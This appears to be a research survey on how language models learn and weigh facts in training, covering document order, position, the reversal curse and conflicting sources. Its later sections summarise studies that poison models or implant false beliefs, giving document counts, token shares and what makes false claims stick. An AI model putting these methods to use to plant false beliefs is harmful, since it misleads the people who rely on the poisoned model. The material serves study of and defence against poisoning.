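In random order, R averaged 0.69 bits per record over a stretch of training. In date order it was at most 0.01 bits, because neighbouring records of the same person almost always named the same employer. Training in date order therefore does little to teach a model to use the year. A model trained this way answered questions about earlier years badly, even when every record carried a date.

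When the training text is in random order, the model can tell the answers apart only by the year, so it learns to use the year. Real training is usually in random order, so written dates should help a model keep old and new versions separate. But the 25 percent result shows that this doesn't make the newer version the default answer. Zhao and Zhu found the same with invented software manuals that gave a version number instead of a year. When the question named no version, a model trained in random order gave the latest details 26 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent when the most recent versions came in order.

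Adding dates to training text may also make a model easier to update. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) trained models on text with its date attached. These models could learn newer facts in a thirtieth of the steps needed to retrain from scratch, without losing older ones.

Naming a year in the question helps a model give a newer answer that it has already learned. When Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues asked Llama 2 for answers as of 2022 and gave it a few examples, its score rose from 17.2 to 27.4, almost as much as with fine-tuning. But naming the year can't make up for text missing from the training data. Fabre and colleagues also named the year in their questions to open models, and the models still did worst on the most recent facts.

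## Whether the place of a statement in its document matters

Fine-tuned models recall facts from the start of a document much better than facts from further down, even though they process the whole document in training and the update formula gives every token the same weight regardless of position. For example, a model is more likely to recall the name of the Skellan Point lighthouse's first keeper if the page it was trained on gives the name in the opening sentence than if the name comes after several paragraphs about rocks and shipwrecks.

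### Facts from the first sentence and from later ones

Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on new documents and tested it on questions about individual sentences. They used two datasets:

- Biographies of 3,000 invented people. Each gave nine attributes in the same order and wording, from birthday to hobby.
- The opening summaries of 5,911 Wikipedia articles filed under the year 2023, which Llama 2 had hardly seen. The main tests used the 2,385 articles about films.

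The models trained on all the biographies or all the film summaries, mixed with questions and answers about some of them. Saito and colleagues then asked about the others. GPT-3.5 had written the film questions from one sentence at a time, so the researchers knew where each answer stood. These are the percentages of film questions that the models answered exactly right:

| Weights | 1st sentence | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th or later |
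|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| 13 billion | 58.1 | 8.7 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 11.6 | 14.7 |
| 70 billion | 65.3 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 22.8 |

Accuracy drops after the first sentence and then stays roughly level. Part of the drop may be due to the kind of fact rather than its position, since first sentences tend to contain simple facts, such as who directed a film, and later sentences more complicated ones.

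To separate the two, Saito and colleagues moved the first sentence of every document to the second, third, fourth or a later position, and trained a separate model on each version. Accuracy on the same questions about that sentence still fell substantially when it came later, both for the film summaries and for the birthdays in the biographies, so position itself matters.

The gap was smaller in the biographies. The 7B model correctly answered 98.4 percent of questions about birthdays, which came first, and 78.7 percent about hobbies, which came last. The decline was uneven, and the model still answered 94.2 percent of questions about favourite foods, which came seventh. The gap may be smaller partly because every sentence in these biographies repeated the person's full name, while later sentences about a film often begin with "It". Repeating the full name in every sentence also helped in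 Allen-Zhu and Li's pretraining experiments. Their classifiers could then identify the employer early in the biography for about half of the people, compared with about 2 percent when later sentences used pronouns.

### Why later sentences are harder to recall

Suppose the lighthouse page has a title and three sentences: "The Skellan Point lighthouse opened in 1868. It stands on a granite ledge. Its first keeper was Edith Varrow." Training raises the probability of each sentence given everything before it:

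p(sentence 3 | title, sentence 1, sentence 2)

The model can therefore learn to produce "Edith Varrow" after the date and the granite ledge together. A question about the first keeper mentions neither, so it lacks part of the cue. The first sentence, which gives the opening date, follows only the title, so the model has to connect that date directly with the lighthouse.

Saito and colleagues tested this explanation using perplexity, which is 1 when a model predicts a text perfectly. On whole training documents, perplexity was almost exactly 1 for every model, so the models had learned the later sentences too. They then measured the perplexity of the moved sentence without the sentences that had preceded it in training. It was higher for sentences that had appeared later in the document, and higher in smaller models.

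A fact's distance from the top of a document may matter less than whether the same information always comes before it. Allen-Zhu and Li grouped the six facts in their biographies into three pairs, such as university and then major. They kept the order within each pair but shuffled the pairs and varied the wording. Their classifiers predicted the second fact of a pair much better once the first had appeared, wherever the pair was in the biography.

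Shuffling a biography's sentences helps only if the model is trained on several orders for the same person. When each person had only one biography, with its sentences in random order, accuracy on questions fell from 9.7 to 4.4 percent. The same applies to a page that exists in a single version, since its later sentences always follow the same earlier ones.

### What narrows the gap

If the model relies too much on the exact preceding text, disturbing that text during training should help. Saito and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

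- Sentence shuffling puts the sentences of a document in a new order during training.
- Random token replacement swaps 20 percent of the input tokens for random ones, while the model still has to predict the original text.
- Attention dropout randomly stops the model from drawing on some of the earlier tokens.

These are the results for film questions, again in percent:

| Model and training | 1st sentence | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th or later |
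|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary | 40.9 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| 7B, shuffling | 51.6 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| 7B, attention dropout | 58.6 | 10.2 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| 7B, token replacement | 60.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| 7B, all three | 65.8 | 24.9 | 29.5 | 37.7 | 33.3 | 24.5 |
| 70B, token replacement | 70.8 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 39.5 | 38.0 | 36.0 |

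Of the three methods, token replacement helped the most. Its benefit hardly shrank when the researchers stopped training the model on the replaced positions, so it came mainly from the noise in the input rather than from practice at restoring damaged words. In the test that moved one sentence, the 70B model with token replacement lost less than 2 percent from the move. The remaining gap in its row of the table is therefore probably due mostly to harder questions.

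Other changes did less. Doubling the length of ordinary training improved answers about the first sentence but barely improved answers about later ones. Training on more questions about later sentences raised the 7B model's average only from 14.9 to 15.6 percent. Adding four rewordings of each summary raised accuracy on the first sentence from 40.9 to 58.1 percent, but accuracy on the sixth and later sentences only from 10.7 to 13.2 percent. ChatGPT, which wrote the rewordings, mostly kept the sentences in their original order despite instructions to vary it.

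These experiments differ from ordinary pretraining in ways that could exaggerate the effect. The models went through a small set of short documents about 100 times, usually with the same wording each time, which made fixed sequences easy to learn. A model that sees a web page once or twice may rely less on the exact text before a sentence, and other pages may state the same fact in a different place. Some developers also add questions and answers in midtraining, which present facts from late in a document without the sentences that preceded them.

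### Distance from the start of the context window

Pretraining experiments have shown a related effect on word-for-word memory. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights from scratch on 83 billion tokens, mostly educational web text, with 2 percent from books. They cut the books into segments of 8,192 tokens, each exactly filling the context window, the text a model can process at once. Some segments appeared once and others up to 128 times.

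When the 8B model received the first 50 tokens of a segment it had seen 128 times, it produced the next 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 of 500 segments. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt began even 64 or 128 tokens into the segment, though longer prompts made up for some of the loss. The 8B model was no better than the 3B model at these later starting points.

Every segment began with a special marker, which could have cued the recitation. Xu and colleagues retrained the 1B model with the marker hidden, and it recited text from the start of the window almost as well as before, so the opening words alone can cue recitation.

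In a further experiment, they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated segment with random excerpts from other books. They then prompted the models with 500 tokens from the part they had kept and compared the next 500 with the original. The overlap score below is the length of the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order, as a fraction of the original's length. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. These are the results for the 8B model:

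| Copies | Overlap, passage at the start | Overlap, passage after 4,000 other tokens | Perplexity, at the start | Perplexity, after 4,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 16.1 | 82.2 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 3.4 | 12.8 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 1.02 | 3.7 |
| 128 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 1.01 | 3.6 |

Even after 128 copies, the model could not recite passages from deep in the window. It had still learned a lot about them, since their perplexity fell from 82 to less than 4. Xu and colleagues propose placing sensitive text deep in the window to prevent recitation, but the drop in perplexity suggests that a model would still learn the text.

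Depth alone probably doesn't explain the result. Hubble's inserted passages must have landed at many depths, yet the 8B model began to reproduce them after 16 copies. Each of those passages was a separate document, whereas the ones that Xu and colleagues moved came directly after unrelated text, with nothing to mark where they began.

The varied text before these passages may also have made them harder to recite but made questions about them easier to answer. According to Saito and colleagues, varying what comes before a fact should make it easier to recall from a question. Hubble showed a similar split between identical and reworded biographies. Xu and colleagues did not ask their models questions, so their results don't show whether facts deep in the window are harder to recall.

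### How packing changes where a document begins

In ordinary pretraining, the software usually joins documents end to end before cutting them into windows, so a document rarely begins at the start of a window. When a cut splits a document, the model cannot use the first part while processing the second.

If the cuts fall at random, the chance that one separates a sentence from the top of its page is roughly

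d / L

where d is the distance between them in tokens and L is the length of the window. With OPEN-1B's windows of 4,096 tokens, a sentence 800 tokens down the page has about a 20 percent chance of losing its connection to the title. If that sentence is "Its first keeper was Edith Varrow", the model can't learn from it which lighthouse she kept. If the sentence names the lighthouse, the cut does less harm, and might even help by removing preceding text that a question would not contain.

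Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, developed a way to avoid most cuts. Their method splits only documents that are longer than a window. It then places the resulting pieces and the whole documents, longest first, each in the window where it leaves the least empty space. In their example, documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens must fit into windows of 8 tokens. Joining and cutting splits three of them, while the new method splits only the 14-token document, which is too long for any window. On a large web corpus with windows of 2,048 tokens, the new method needed only 0.0024 percent more windows than joining and cutting.

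They trained models with 13 billion weights on 500 billion tokens using each method. Fewer cuts clearly improved the models' use of text in the prompt, but had little effect on stored knowledge. With windows of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose from 43.9 to 46.7 percent on a set of hard science questions, but hardly changed on an easier set or on trivia questions.

Ding and colleagues suggest that cutting documents mainly harms knowledge of rare facts, because a model can learn common facts from other documents that were left whole. As evidence, they report that 15 percent of the hard questions concerned pairs of terms that rarely appear together, compared with 9 percent of the easy ones. The difference is modest, and the hard questions may also require more reasoning. The argument still applies to the lighthouse keeper's name, which a model can learn from only one page.

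Packing also determines which text comes before a page. In the standard method, the model can draw on everything earlier in the window, including unrelated documents. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) found that the unrelated text distracts the model and makes it worse. One remedy is intra-document masking, which lets each token draw only on earlier tokens from its own document. Another is to pack related documents together, which improved knowledge memorization by 9.8 percent.

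Some newer models use the first remedy. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean and English model, compared several kinds of masking and adopted this one after it raised the average benchmark score from 43.4 to 44.5 percent. With such masking, a sentence's distance from the top of its own document matters, but its distance from the start of the window should matter much less.

### The order of words within a sentence

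Position matters even within a single sentence. A model trained on "The first keeper of the Skellan Point lighthouse was Edith Varrow" learns to predict the name from the lighthouse, but doesn't directly learn the reverse, so it may be unable to say where Edith Varrow worked.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave this failure its name. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, each in 30 wordings. Some always put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always put it after. These are the percentages of correct answers from the largest model:

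| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The model had learned nothing in the reverse direction. Given a description, it gave the correct name no higher a log probability than a random name from the same data. Adding facts about other people, stated in both orders, to the training data did not help. Yet models can easily reverse such a statement when it is in the prompt.

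Berglund and colleagues also found signs of the problem with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given a parent it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4's training data is not public, though the web presumably contains many more sentences that start with the celebrity than with the parent.

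A larger corpus doesn't solve this problem, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. A few facts are very common and most are rare, so even trillions of tokens will contain many facts in only one order. The paper's remedy is to train on each text forwards and backwards, while keeping the words in names in their normal order.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) traced the failure to the weights of simplified models, where strengthening the link from A to B does not strengthen the link from B to A. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result but showed that the failure is not inevitable. They added sentences with no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". In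 their simplified model, these sentences push training towards weights that also store the reverse link. In a real model with 1 billion weights, the same kind of sentences raised success on reversed questions from almost zero to about 50 percent.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the failure to how models represent names. When they gave each person or thing a single symbol, standard models learned to reverse new facts well. They argue that with ordinary names made of several tokens, a model represents a person differently when reading the name than when predicting it, and fails to connect the two representations. Training can also make the model confuse people whose names overlap.

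Models can learn to answer reversed questions without connecting a fact to its reverse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained Gemma 3 4B to restore hidden words in a sentence, so that it sometimes had to predict the earlier name from the later one. It then answered 45 percent of reversed questions about invented celebrities, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When the researchers never hid the earlier name, accuracy fell to zero. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two unrelated facts, which suggests that the model had stored them separately.

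The largest models still have more trouble with reversed questions, but they can often recognize the answer. Calderon and colleagues found that the disadvantage disappeared when models chose the answer from a list. Working through intermediate steps before answering also helped, most of all with reversed questions and rare facts. Both methods probably help because they put the missing name into the text. Once "Skellan Point lighthouse" is among the options, the model can start from the lighthouse, as it did in training, and check whether it leads to Edith Varrow.

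### Reading a long prompt

These effects concern what a model learns in training. They are different from "lost in the middle", the tendency of models to overlook information halfway through a long prompt. The pattern also differs, since a model often uses the end of a prompt well, while the fine-tuned models of Saito and colleagues recalled the ends of their training documents poorly.

How much models neglect the middle of a prompt also depends on the prompt's length. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found the neglect strongest in prompts that filled up to half of the context window. In longer prompts, models no longer did better with information at the beginning, and they did better the closer the information was to the end. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), position in the prompt strongly affects models with fewer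 than 32 billion weights but hardly affects models that reason at length before answering.

Language models also answer much more reliably from text in the prompt than from memory. When Saito and colleagues put the relevant film summary in the prompt, Llama 2 7B answered 90.6 percent of the questions correctly without any training on the summaries. Their best fine-tuned model, answering from memory, scored 50.8 percent on the same measure.

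## What happens when other texts contradict the statement

Most of the experiments described so far used invented people and events, which no other text could contradict. Web pages often contradict each other. Suppose that 30 pages name Edith Varrow as the first keeper of the Skellan Point lighthouse, and 10 name Samuel Orde.

### When probabilities follow the counts

The loss formula suggests a simple answer. Suppose all 40 pages lead up to the name with the same words, and the model gives Varrow the probability p and Orde the rest. Its average loss on the name is

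L(p) = −(30/40) ln p − (10/40) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p is 0.75, which is Varrow's share of the pages. Nothing in the formula depends on which name is right.

The answer a user sees also depends on how the software picks words. If it draws them at random according to their probabilities, one answer in four will name Orde, but none will if it always takes the most likely word. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes much the same outcomes, in which a model may either choose at random among similarly likely answers or give the most frequent one.

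The effect of wrong pages also depends on whether they agree with each other. Suppose only ten pages name Varrow, and the other 30 each name a different person. Varrow then has a probability of 25 percent and each rival has 2.5 percent, so software that picks the most likely name still answers correctly, even though three quarters of the pages are wrong. If all 30 named Orde, the software would wrongly answer Orde.

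### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favor the answer that appears more often in their training text. The text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, each wrong solution contained a random error, one of about twelve possible for that problem. In another, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

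Krestnikov then measured how much of the probability went to the right answer:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

The sum includes every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced. A model that matched the counts would score 50 percent. Comparing the right answer with a single wrong one would exaggerate the preference, because the model may spread the wrong half of its probability over many answers, as in the example with 30 different names. By that kind of comparison, the largest model in the main experiment chose the right answer 87 percent of the time. These are the shares:

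| Weights | Random errors | Random errors, second corpus | One false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest model assigned 59 percent of the probability to the right answer, somewhat more than the counts predict. The smallest model was at chance on the second corpus and far below it on the first. Small models give a lot of probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training, so these low scores don't mean that they favour errors. In a related test, a model of the smallest size scored only 64 percent after training on text with no errors.

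When the errors followed one false rule, no model favoured the right answer. The same contrast appeared in models with up to 3 billion weights.

Correct solutions follow the same rules in every problem, so learning from one helps the model predict others. Random errors follow no shared rule, so the model would have to memorize each one separately. But if the wrong solutions all make the same error, such as dropping a minus sign, each one also helps the model predict the rest. Both sets of answers are then about equally easy to learn, and the model's preference depends on how common each set is. Models preferred the false answer in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of comparisons when 80 percent did.

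Krestnikov originally explained the result through compression, arguing that training favours the shortest total description of the text, counting both the rules and their exceptions. The right answer's share should therefore rise as the false rule takes longer to state. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that required storing 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. The right answer's share in the largest model was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent, so it did not rise with the length of the rule. The current version of the paper keeps compression only as the motivation for the experiments.

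The right answer's share depended on whether the model could predict the error. In models with 418 million weights or more, it was about 55 to 57 percent when each error in the training text was chosen at random, and about 44 percent when a visible digit in the problem determined the error. Even in the second case, the models gave the right answer more probability than the wrong answer that the digit selected, and Krestnikov notes that they may simply have become less sure of the right answer. The rule that stored a single number is also an exception to the general pattern, since it was perfectly consistent and models still slightly favoured the right answer. That rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

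The preference for right answers may not extend to facts like the lighthouse keeper's name, which no rule can predict. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with a consistent substitution, such as Japan for every mention of France. The models did not favour the original version. If the same wrong name spreads from page to page, a model may therefore learn it as readily as the right one, but if each writer makes a different mistake, the model can still favour the right name.

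### Overturning what a model already knows

Krestnikov trained models on the right and wrong answers together, but a new false claim on the web may contradict something a model has already learned. Researchers have studied this by further training existing models on false documents.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents for each of 24 false facts. The documents imitated news articles, textbooks and other kinds of text, averaged about 500 tokens, and all took the fact for granted. The researchers mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on one fact at a time. The facts fell into four groups:

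- events after the model's training data ended, which that data could not contradict;
- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues call the result an implanted belief if the model also uses the fact in related tasks and keeps to it when challenged. Most of the facts in the first three groups met this standard. The model kept to them even when a prompt warned that its fine-tuning had included something false, or when a second model argued against them for four turns. It kept to the blatant errors less consistently. The model would use the false law of gravity to solve a physics problem, yet could identify the law as false when asked to criticize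 a text that stated it.

The model usually began to give answers based on the false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Training worked better when the original model had assigned the false version a higher probability, and this initial probability explained about 60 percent of the variation on most tests. Earlier knowledge therefore seems to compete with new text. When the researchers revised a set of poor documents to agree with each other and state the false fact more directly, the model treated it as true much more often. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

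This set-up strongly favours the false fact, because the false documents come last and no new text contradicts them. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show how far such late training can outweigh the number of earlier mentions. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements giving a false capital for each of several countries, such as Berlin for France, and trained matching models on the same statements with the true capitals. Web pages must name Paris as the capital of France far more than 1,000 times, yet after the false training the models preferred the false capital on 96 to 100 percent of direct tests.

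The old answer had not disappeared, though. Tian and Rizoiu also used the models in a guessing game with eight cities on cards. A program asked seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among certain cards, then picked the card that best fitted the model's answers. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | False capital preferred, direct test | False card picked, after true and false training | Right card picked, after true and false training |
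|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 100% | 6.9% and 21.3% | 56.5% and 34.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% and 13.4% | 88.1% and 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% and 2.8% | 95.8% and 88.4% |

Llama almost always preferred the false capital in a direct test but still led the program to the right card 88 percent of the time. This may be because the direct tests resembled the training statements. The game's questions did not resemble them, so Llama's answers in the game may have drawn more on what it had learned earlier.

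Training can also greatly change a model's probabilities without changing its answer. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In those cases, the false capital's log probability per token had been 18.4 below the true one's, and the training cut the gap to 0.15. A few more false statements might have reversed the answer. Later training on true statements restored the right answers to direct questions but did not correct the decisions in the game.

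Tian and Rizoiu then tested a false claim from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. They then prompted it for summaries and opinions about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. After training on the misleading posts, 15 of its 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected versions and 1 of 36 after the neutral text.

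The wording of the posts mattered more than the figure they gave. When the researchers changed the figure to the correct 24 but kept the misleading description, a model trained on the posts still said there had been arson arrests. Models also repeated the story of the arrests after they could no longer reproduce the exact figure. The experiment is small, and its three training runs varied widely, with 2, 5 and 8 such answers out of 12.

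### Medical misinformation and its competitors

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, instead put the false text into pretraining, where the rest of the corpus could contradict it. They replaced 0.001 percent of the training tokens with medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this made harmful answers to adversarial prompts 4.8 percent more common, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

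The false claims competed with other medical text in the training data. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in the Pile, the corpus they altered, and found that most came from research papers and abstracts in PubMed, a medical database. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and specific drug names were among the rarest. But a paper can mention a drug without addressing the false claim about it, so these counts don't show how many texts contradicted each claim.

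A false statement's share of the whole corpus is a poor measure of how well it competes with texts that contradict it. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens contains 2,000 false articles about a drug, each 500 tokens long. They make up 0.001 percent of the corpus. If the corpus also contains 500 accurate articles of the same length about that drug, the false ones are 80 percent of the text on the subject. If it contains 200,000 accurate articles, they are about 1 percent. If the model's probabilities roughly follow these counts, the false articles should have a much stronger effect in the first case, although their share of the corpus is the same. Results for rare drugs and common conditions might differ for the same reason.

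### Whether models learn to rely on some sources more

So far, we have assumed that every statement counts equally, whoever made it. A model could do better by learning more from sources that have been reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) showed that models can learn this way without anyone designing it into the training.

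They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages. In the first, they replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that a question might ask what "xyz" did for a living. Separate lines of text linked each string to a name, such as Cleopatra. Each line began with one of two tags, also random strings. Lines with the first tag always agreed with the answers to the training questions, and lines with the second never did.

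In the second stage, the model trained only on new lines about new strings and people. All of these lines were correct, whichever tag they carried. The model then answered questions about the new strings better when their lines had carried the reliable tag. It had predicted both kinds of line about equally well during training, so it had also learned the words of the lines with the unreliable tag but made less use of them in its answers.

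The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion weights, and it grew with model size and when the tags were a better guide to reliability. But when the researchers asked the model directly whom a string stood for, it did better on lines with a third tag, which it had never seen, than on lines with the reliable tag, a result they could not explain.

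A tag works here because the text that follows it helps the model predict other text, and a website's name might work the same way. In a study of how much knowledge a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk, which consisted of random facts about other people. The junk did not contradict the biographies, but the model stored much less of the useful knowledge unless it trained for far longer. The reduction was smaller when the researchers put the same special token in front of every useful text, much as a site's name might appear on all its pages. With this token and 300 exposures to each biography, the model stored as much as it had with 100 exposures and no junk.

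Experiments with real web addresses support only part of this picture. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with each page's address attached did as well on benchmarks as one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Adding a score for each page's educational quality, or labels for its topic and format, did not noticeably change how fast the model learned. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) replaced the addresses with scrambled codes and concluded that addresses mainly serve to group documents from the same source. A scrambled code has no reputation of its own, though a model could still learn which codes go with useful text, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model did with random tags.

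Labels can also hurt performance. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), models trained on artificial languages with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text a short prompt came from. With longer prompts, they caught up and then did better on later tasks. None of these label experiments tested which of two contradictory claims a model learns.

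Style may matter as well. According to Krestnikov, *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that when training texts conflict, models tend to follow the more formal and better-presented ones. Similarly, when Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents in everyday language, the documents were somewhat less effective at teaching false facts on some tests. However, naming well-known people and institutions worked no better than naming invented ones or none.

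The tag experiment tested something different, so the two results may not conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first gave their model a clear record of which tag to rely on. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed with each other, so their experiment didn't test whether credibility matters when sources disagree. If a national newspaper and a hobbyist named different keepers, including the newspaper's name in the text might still make a model more likely to repeat its version, though the evidence suggests the effect would be modest.

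### Statements marked as false

People who publish a false claim sometimes say that it is false, as in a fact-check or a piece of fiction. Slocum and colleagues tested whether such a warning stops a model from learning the claim. They began every document with a note that the document was synthetic and meant to make models accept something false. In a second version, a longer note also identified the false parts of the document.

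Both notes weakened the blatant errors but had little or no effect on the more plausible facts. The model could understand the notes, since it easily recognized the documents as false when asked about them. Making the notes more prominent did not help either.

This may happen because the training loss rewards the model for predicting every token of the document, including those of the false claim. The warning becomes context for predicting the claim, and nothing in the update treats the claim as something to reject. A later question doesn't include the warning, so the model can repeat the claim without it.

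One kind of label that did work was an instruction that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. After the researchers trained the model on conversations containing this instruction, it no longer gave the false answers when the instruction was absent. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model had learned them as part of a role. The same kind of instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened the effect of the false facts but did not remove it for every fact.

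After the note at the top, these documents stated the false fact at length as if it were true. A real fact-check usually denies the claim in the same sentence and gives the right answer, so it also adds a copy of the competing statement. The experiment therefore shows that a general warning is weak protection, but it doesn't show that fact-checks spread the claims they correct.

### Why reading is different from learning

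A chatbot that searches the web may find contradictory pages and have to choose between them while composing its answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied this with 13 models and fictional people, places and organizations. Each prompt contained two tables that gave different values for the same detail, such as a person's nationality. The researchers measured how the answer changed when they named a source for each table:

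preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

Most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. So popularity can affect how a model treats a page if the prompt mentions popularity, even though the training formula has no term for it.

Repetition often outweighed these preferences. The researchers set a table from a government agency against a conflicting one from social media, then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

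| Change to the social media side | Average change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| The table appears twice, from two users | 33.9 |
| The table appears twice, from the same user | 30.0 |
| The table appears once, credited to two users | 6.2 |

Showing the models the same words twice had a much larger effect than telling them that two people agreed. Instructing them to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference.

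Dates are another strong cue. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven models a written summary and a series of measurements that pointed to opposite conclusions about a risk. The models followed the more recent source fairly consistently. They were less consistent when the prompt instead showed that one source was unreliable, through a note about corrupted observations or missing values. The source that came later in the prompt also tended to have more influence.

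A model may use a source even when it recognizes that the source is poor. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models a single document from an untrustworthy source, such as fan fiction, and told them to give no answer if they lacked reliable information. Every model repeated the document's claim more than 35 percent of the time, and most did so almost always. The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the poor one. Models that reasoned at length before answering did best.

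During training, by contrast, a model usually has no chance to compare the two texts. The page naming Varrow and the page naming Orde may be thousands of updates apart. Each changes the weights, but the second update doesn't involve rereading the first page. Even if both pages appear in the same context window, the update rewards the model for predicting each name where it appears, rather than for deciding which is right.

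The same cue can therefore work differently in a prompt than in training data. When models chose between tables in a prompt, crediting a table to a government agency or newspaper influenced their choice, even though these sources were invented. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, naming well-known or invented institutions in training documents made no difference. Models follow dates in a prompt, but Zhao and Zhu's model, which was trained on dated records in random order, usually failed to give the latest answer unless the question named a year. Repetition helps in both settings, but deduplication can remove identical copies before training, while a search may return all of them.

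How firmly a model holds a fact also depends on whether it read the fact in a prompt or learned it in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to treat any facts listed in a prompt as true. These models kept to the listed facts better than an ordinary model did, but in an argument they gave them up more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact gave up that fact.
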